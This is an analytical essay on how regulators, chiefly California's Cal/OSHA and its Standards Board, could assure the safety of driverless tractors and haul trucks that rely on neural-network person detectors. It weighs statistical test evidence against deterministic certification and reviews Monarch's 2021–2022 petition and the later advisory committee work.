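The best argument for requiring deterministic assurance is that an average miss rate can hide the people a detector always misses. A network that misses one person in 20,000 may miss everybody who is lying under a grey blanket, and testers will find this out only if their sample includes such a person. An engineer can work out beforehand whom a simple laser scanner will miss, such as somebody lying below the beam, and the site can keep people out of that position. The scanner's blind spots also stay the same, whereas retraining can give a network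 new ones.

The main reply to those who prefer deterministic assurance is that following prescribed methods does not measure a failure rate. A PL d certificate for conventional stopping software records that engineers did the required work, not how often the software fails. Defenders of deterministic assurance can answer that software written this way has a good record in service. That is probably true, but it is a statistical argument, and updates and unnoticed failures weaken it in the same way they weaken a claim about a neural network.

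Deterministic assurance also shows only that a detector meets its specification, so somebody has to count results in the field whichever technology the maker chooses.

Applied strictly, this view would rule out most on-board detection for a haul truck at full speed, because certified sensors don't reach far enough. The view is much more convincing for a slow machine on open ground, where a certified sensor is enough. A maker that relies on a neural network alone for such a machine should have to explain why.

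### Accepting a machine that does better than people

Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025) quotes Tim Bucher, chief executive of the driverless-tractor company Agtonomy, as saying that artificial intelligence already drives and makes decisions at least as well as a human, and "should be considered an operator". The quotation doesn't include a measurement that would prove this claim about ability.

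The best argument for accepting statistical evidence for autonomous machines is that manned ones kill people while regulators wait. Monarch Tractor's *Petition for Updated Regulations Related to Operation of Agricultural Equipment* (2021) states that tractor accidents cause about a third of farm deaths each year and that most tractor deaths come from rollovers. A driverless tractor has no driver to kill in a rollover, even if it detects people poorly. Delay can also keep workers near chemicals. *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) describes autonomous machines that let organic vineyards fight disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of spray, although California's code still requires a human to direct them.

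Driverless machines may benefit some people while putting others at greater risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that manned tractors kill nine drivers and one bystander in 10 million hours, and driverless ones kill no drivers and four bystanders. Total deaths fall by 60%, so every 10 million hours of delay leads to six more deaths, but the risk to bystanders quadruples. Drivers have training and some control over the danger, while a farmhand on foot or a neighbour's child has neither.

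A regulator could require a machine to be safer overall and no more dangerous to bystanders, which seems fair but is much harder to prove. By the 3/λ rule, showing that a driverless tractor kills no more than one bystander in 10 million hours would take 30 million hours of operation without such a death, more than any maker can collect before approval.

Whether a machine is "better than a human" also depends on which human it is compared with. A fair comparison would use a driver wearing a seat belt in a tractor with a roll bar, since these prevent many of the same deaths as removing the driver. A farm can also get much of the benefit of driverless machines without relying on the detector, by running them in fields where nobody else is present. The harm caused by delay is a strong reason to take drivers off dangerous machines, but a weaker reason to let those machines work among people on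 foot.

### Using statistics alongside conventional protection

John Shutske, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who advised California's regulators, recommends a "layered approach". He wants detailed performance data on the safety system and its components, several seasons of data on what the system "sees", design standards, compliance with functional safety standards, and a risk assessment that involves dealers and users as well as designers. This is close to the third view, though he doesn't explicitly ask for a separate protective layer. The simple safety channel that Zhao and colleagues describe is closer to such a layer.

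Pairing a neural network with a conventional protective layer is appealing because it reduces the testing needed to support a low failure rate. If the network misses one person in 200 and the conventional layer fails to protect one in 100 of those people, the machine fails to protect one person in 20,000. Supporting the two rates separately takes about 600 and 300 encounters without a failure, whereas showing that the network alone achieves one in 20,000 would take about 60,000.

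The 300 encounters have to involve people whom the network misses, and at one miss in 200 it takes 60,000 ordinary encounters to find 300 of them. The saving in testing is real only if engineers can show that the layer works as well on those people as on others, so most of it depends on an engineering argument that the layer's failures are independent of the network's. This is a good reason to want both kinds of evidence, but it means that a maker can't just multiply two test results.

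Critics can fairly object that some machines have no suitable conventional sensor, and that a safety case leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. Access control partly answers the first objection for haul trucks, because it can provide some of the conventional protection. The second is harder to answer while no standard sets a permitted number of misses, a problem similar to one California has worked on for years.

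### California's operator rule

Section 3441(b) of Title 8, the state's workplace safety code, requires all self-propelled farm equipment to have "an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" while it moves under its own power. The rule dates from the 1970s, when some tractors steered themselves along furrows and could not detect people in their way. It makes an exception for these tractors if the operator stays within 10 feet of the controls with a good view and the tractor does not exceed 2 mph.

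Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces California's workplace safety code, evaluates proposed changes to it, but only the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board can adopt them. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) asked the Board to allow autonomous farm machines in November 2018. The Board refused on 16 May 2019, after Cal/OSHA found very little empirical research on the machines' safety.

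Monarch, a California maker of electric tractors, spent nearly two years negotiating a trial with Cal/OSHA. *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation* (Kernazitskas, 2022) records that Cal/OSHA approved a temporary experimental variance for two employers on 6 August 2021, valid for up to five years. The employers were the Wente and Crocker & Starr vineyards. Agri-Pulse's *Labor groups aim to block autonomous tractors in California* calls the variance a one-year exemption, but the Board's papers contradict this.

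Under the variance, the tractor gives a warning when somebody is 16 to 33 feet away, slows at 7 to 16 feet and stops inside 7 feet. An operator first has to ride on it for up to 500 hours or a year. The tractor then runs for 500 hours, covering all four seasons, with nobody on board and a remote operator on site. It can't advance to the next stage if there has been a close call, and Cal/OSHA has to be satisfied with the data before each advance.

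### What Monarch asked for and offered

Monarch's petition to change the rule is dated 15 December 2021, and the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's decision gives that as the date of receipt. The online list in the Board's *Petition Decisions* gives 20 December.

Monarch proposed turning much of the variance into a general exception, but its draft was looser than the variance. Manufacturers would certify their own technology, and the draft left out the condition that Cal/OSHA be satisfied with the data. The draft referred to three stages but listed only two. It also omitted the speed limits that Monarch recommended elsewhere in the petition, 5 mph at work and 10 mph on private roads. A tractor would need a perception system "capable of detecting" people and would have to stop before anyone came within 7 feet, but the draft set no permitted miss rate and no test for either requirement.

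The two stages would also have been a weak statistical test. A tractor that fails dangerously every 333 hours on average has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Monarch treats about 520 hours as a year's use, so such a tractor would fail dangerously more than once a year.

In the petition, Monarch reported 760 hours without an incident. At the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's meeting on 16 June 2022, Monarch's head of government relations, Jake Winters, said that the tractors had worked more than 1,300 hours in autonomous modes and identified 131,758 humans, with no accidents, injuries or close calls (transcript, *Public Meeting and Business Meeting*, 2022).

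At 95% confidence, 1,300 hours without a failure support a failure rate below about one per 430 hours. That bound is about 2,300 times the upper limit for PL d. An operator was on board for at least some of those hours and could have braked.

The count of 131,758 detections includes only people the tractor identified, so it can't show how many it missed without an independent record of everyone who came near. It also works out at about 100 detections an hour, so the cameras probably counted the same workers repeatedly. The count would support a miss rate below one in 44,000, better than the earlier tractor target of one in 20,000, only if each detection were an independent encounter and the tractor had missed no one.

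AEM's representative, Jeff Jurgens, admitted that the industry lacked extensive data on autonomous farm equipment, so he cited mining instead. He said that more than 900 Caterpillar and Komatsu trucks had covered 90 million miles since 1994 without a "system-related" lost-time injury. At an assumed 25 km/h, this is nearly 6 million hours, a respectable record for the mines. However, it doesn't show how often the trucks failed to detect people, and the term "system-related" could let a company leave out an accident that it blamed on a driver or on site procedures. Jurgens also mentioned robots in 111 supermarkets, but they have little in common with a tractor in a vineyard.

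### Objections and the vote

Cal/OSHA recommended refusal on 7 April 2022. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's (2022) summary, Cal/OSHA thought the technology might make farm work safer but found the dataset "too small" to show that an autonomous tractor was as safe as a human operator. Cal/OSHA also rejected Monarch's argument that software might already count as the "operator".

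The Board's staff disagreed in part. Kernazitskas thought the rule might be ambiguous for a machine whose controls are on a laptop or phone, and on 29 April he recommended that the Board convene an advisory committee. The committee would have discussed restarts, sensor maintenance and "benchmark requirements" for detecting workers. He noted that companies were already developing or running autonomous farm machines in the state, so employers and workers needed common rules.

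Unions and worker advocates opposed the petition, and the Operating Engineers' Local 3 also opposed the trial. Before the vote, labour groups warned that the technology could put workers' lives at risk. A more specific objection concerned the quality of the data. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*, Board member Laura Stock agreed that workers at the two vineyards were "surely very fearful of speaking up", and her colleague Barbara Burgel was shocked that Cal/OSHA had not made sure Monarch chose a farm with union representation. If frightened workers don't report close calls, a record of zero close calls is weak evidence of safety, however many hours it covers.

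Stavros Vougloukas, who researches farm robots at the University of California, Davis, gave the most balanced testimony. He said no existing standard was mature enough to supply benchmarks, and many dangerous situations would appear only after long use on many farms. He thought two sites were too few to reveal them, but he found Monarch's wording "too vague to ensure a minimum level of safety". He proposed a committee that would set benchmarks, let companies expand in steps and revise the benchmarks as data came in.

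The Board rejected the petition that day by four votes to three, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). It shared Cal/OSHA's concern about the data and expected to decide after the trial whether new rules were needed. Winters had pointed out that the variance would end only if the Board ruled on a permanent variance, the state adopted a new regulation, or five years passed, so waiting for the trial meant waiting until 6 August 2026.

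He had also asked how much data the Board needed to begin writing a rule. The decision does not answer this, and it gives no target failure rate, number of encounters or figure for human operators. The Board reasonably refused the petition, given its loose draft and thin evidence, but it was unreasonable to wait for the trial to settle the matter, because the trial could never have produced enough hours. Even 20 tractors working 1,000 hours a year for five years would have reached 100,000 hours, one-thirtieth of what a claim at the upper limit of PL d requires. The Board would have learned more from a few thousand staged encounters with an independent count of misses.

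### From the vote to late 2026

On 21 November 2024 the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board told its staff to convene an advisory committee after all. The invitation, *Virtual Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), set the meeting for 26 March 2025 and listed a plan for data collection among its goals. At that first meeting, Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers said that the industry needed to collect data under the existing law to update it. Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards, proxy data in autonomous agriculture* notes that the same law could curtail the trials.

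Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, apparently from late 2025, describes the outcome. The committee found almost no injury data from California or abroad, largely because accident reports don't separate autonomous tractors from conventional ones. Staff offered the Board four options:

| Option | Evidence it would rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines near people | Physical limits on the harm a machine can do | Excludes most full-size tractors |
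| Require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing | Supervised operating experience | Needs a rule for when testing is over |
| Require Cal/OSHA's approval before sale, and reports of accidents and near misses | A case for each machine, then its record in use | Needs expert staff and stated targets |
| Take no new action | Variances for individual employers | Slow, and little used so far |

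The evidence and weaknesses described here are inferred from the options. Allowing light machines is the closest to conventional protection, because a low enough speed and weight can limit an injury even if the detector fails. But this option would not help many current products. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* gives speeds of 8 to 12 mph for commercial models and objects that farms in other states use equipment far beyond Cal/OSHA's proposed limits.

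Industry groups disliked all three options for new rules. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau wanted the state to accept machines that meet international safety standards. That would not set a common requirement for detector performance, because ISO 18497 lets the manufacturer choose the pass mark. Miiller warned that hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Connie Bowen, an investor, said that young companies raise money on 18-month timelines and can't wait a year or more for permits. Rob Carrion of the Operating Engineers, a labour union, wanted more information on incidents and near misses. Shutske and other safety specialists called for black-box recording of near misses and a review of each model meant to work near people.

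According to Agri-Pulse, a Cal/OSHA memo, apparently from 2024, already allows driverless machines where no workers are in the zone of danger, which in practice means empty fields. This makes delay less harmful for farms, because mowing and spraying can often be done with nobody else around. The memo doesn't help vineyards whose crews work in the same rows as the machine.

The operator rule was still in force in late 2026. In November the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* announced that a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment would be held online on 1 December 2026. It listed the sections of the code to be revised as "TBD", so the Board had apparently not decided which rules it might change. Monarch's variance was due to expire in August unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

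### What other regulators and committees have said

Few machinery regulators have addressed the question directly. Most of their positions have to be inferred from rules written for other purposes.

| Body or document | What it states | What this suggests for a learned person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cal/OSHA, 2022 | The dataset was too small to show equivalence with a human operator | A larger dataset might be enough, but Cal/OSHA has not said so |
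| NSW Resources Regulator, 2019 | Companies often assume controls are adequate because they know of no earlier incident | A clean accident record alone would not persuade it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Some autonomous machines must detect people; no miss rate is set | Test statistics can support a maker's case but do not guarantee acceptance |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Allows "proven in use" claims and recommends probabilistic testing | Statistics are admissible for an unchanged component in matching conditions |
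| IEC TS 62998-1 | Makes no provision for "proven in use" arguments | A sensor's good record in service can't replace the required tests |

Cal/OSHA objected to the amount of data and did not ask for a proof that the network met a complete specification, so its position is less strict than it may look. But Kernazitskas reports Cal/OSHA as saying that smart features can improve safety "when perfectly reliable", a standard that neither a network nor a human driver could meet.

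ISO and IEC come closest to answering this question in clause 10.2.5 of TR 5469, which covers the design of AI systems with statistical evaluation. The clause comes after switching, supervision and redundancy in the part of the report on system architecture. This placement is consistent with the view that statistics should be used alongside other protection, but doesn't establish it. Because TR 5469 is only guidance, manufacturers and assessors can't cite the clause as either permitting or prohibiting reliance on test results alone.

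The successor, TS 22440, is still in draft, so it doesn't yet settle how far assurance may rely on statistics. EU notified bodies will have to decide sooner, because the Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. None appears to have said publicly how many encounters it would require, or whether it would approve a network with no conventional layer behind it.

Road and aviation regulation offer comparisons, though neither sets a precedent for farm or mining machines. California's Department of Motor Vehicles regulates self-driving cars in tiers, and Cal/OSHA's staff loosely modelled their testing option on this. Miiller objects that a few large carmakers can manage such a process more easily than dozens of small robot companies. Vougloukas preferred the example of drone deliveries. He said the US Federal Aviation Administration sets minimum requirements for them, then develops benchmarks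 from data that selected companies collect. This approach would suit tractors better than waiting for one company's trial to end, provided the first farms have enough conventional protection to make the detector's early mistakes survivable.
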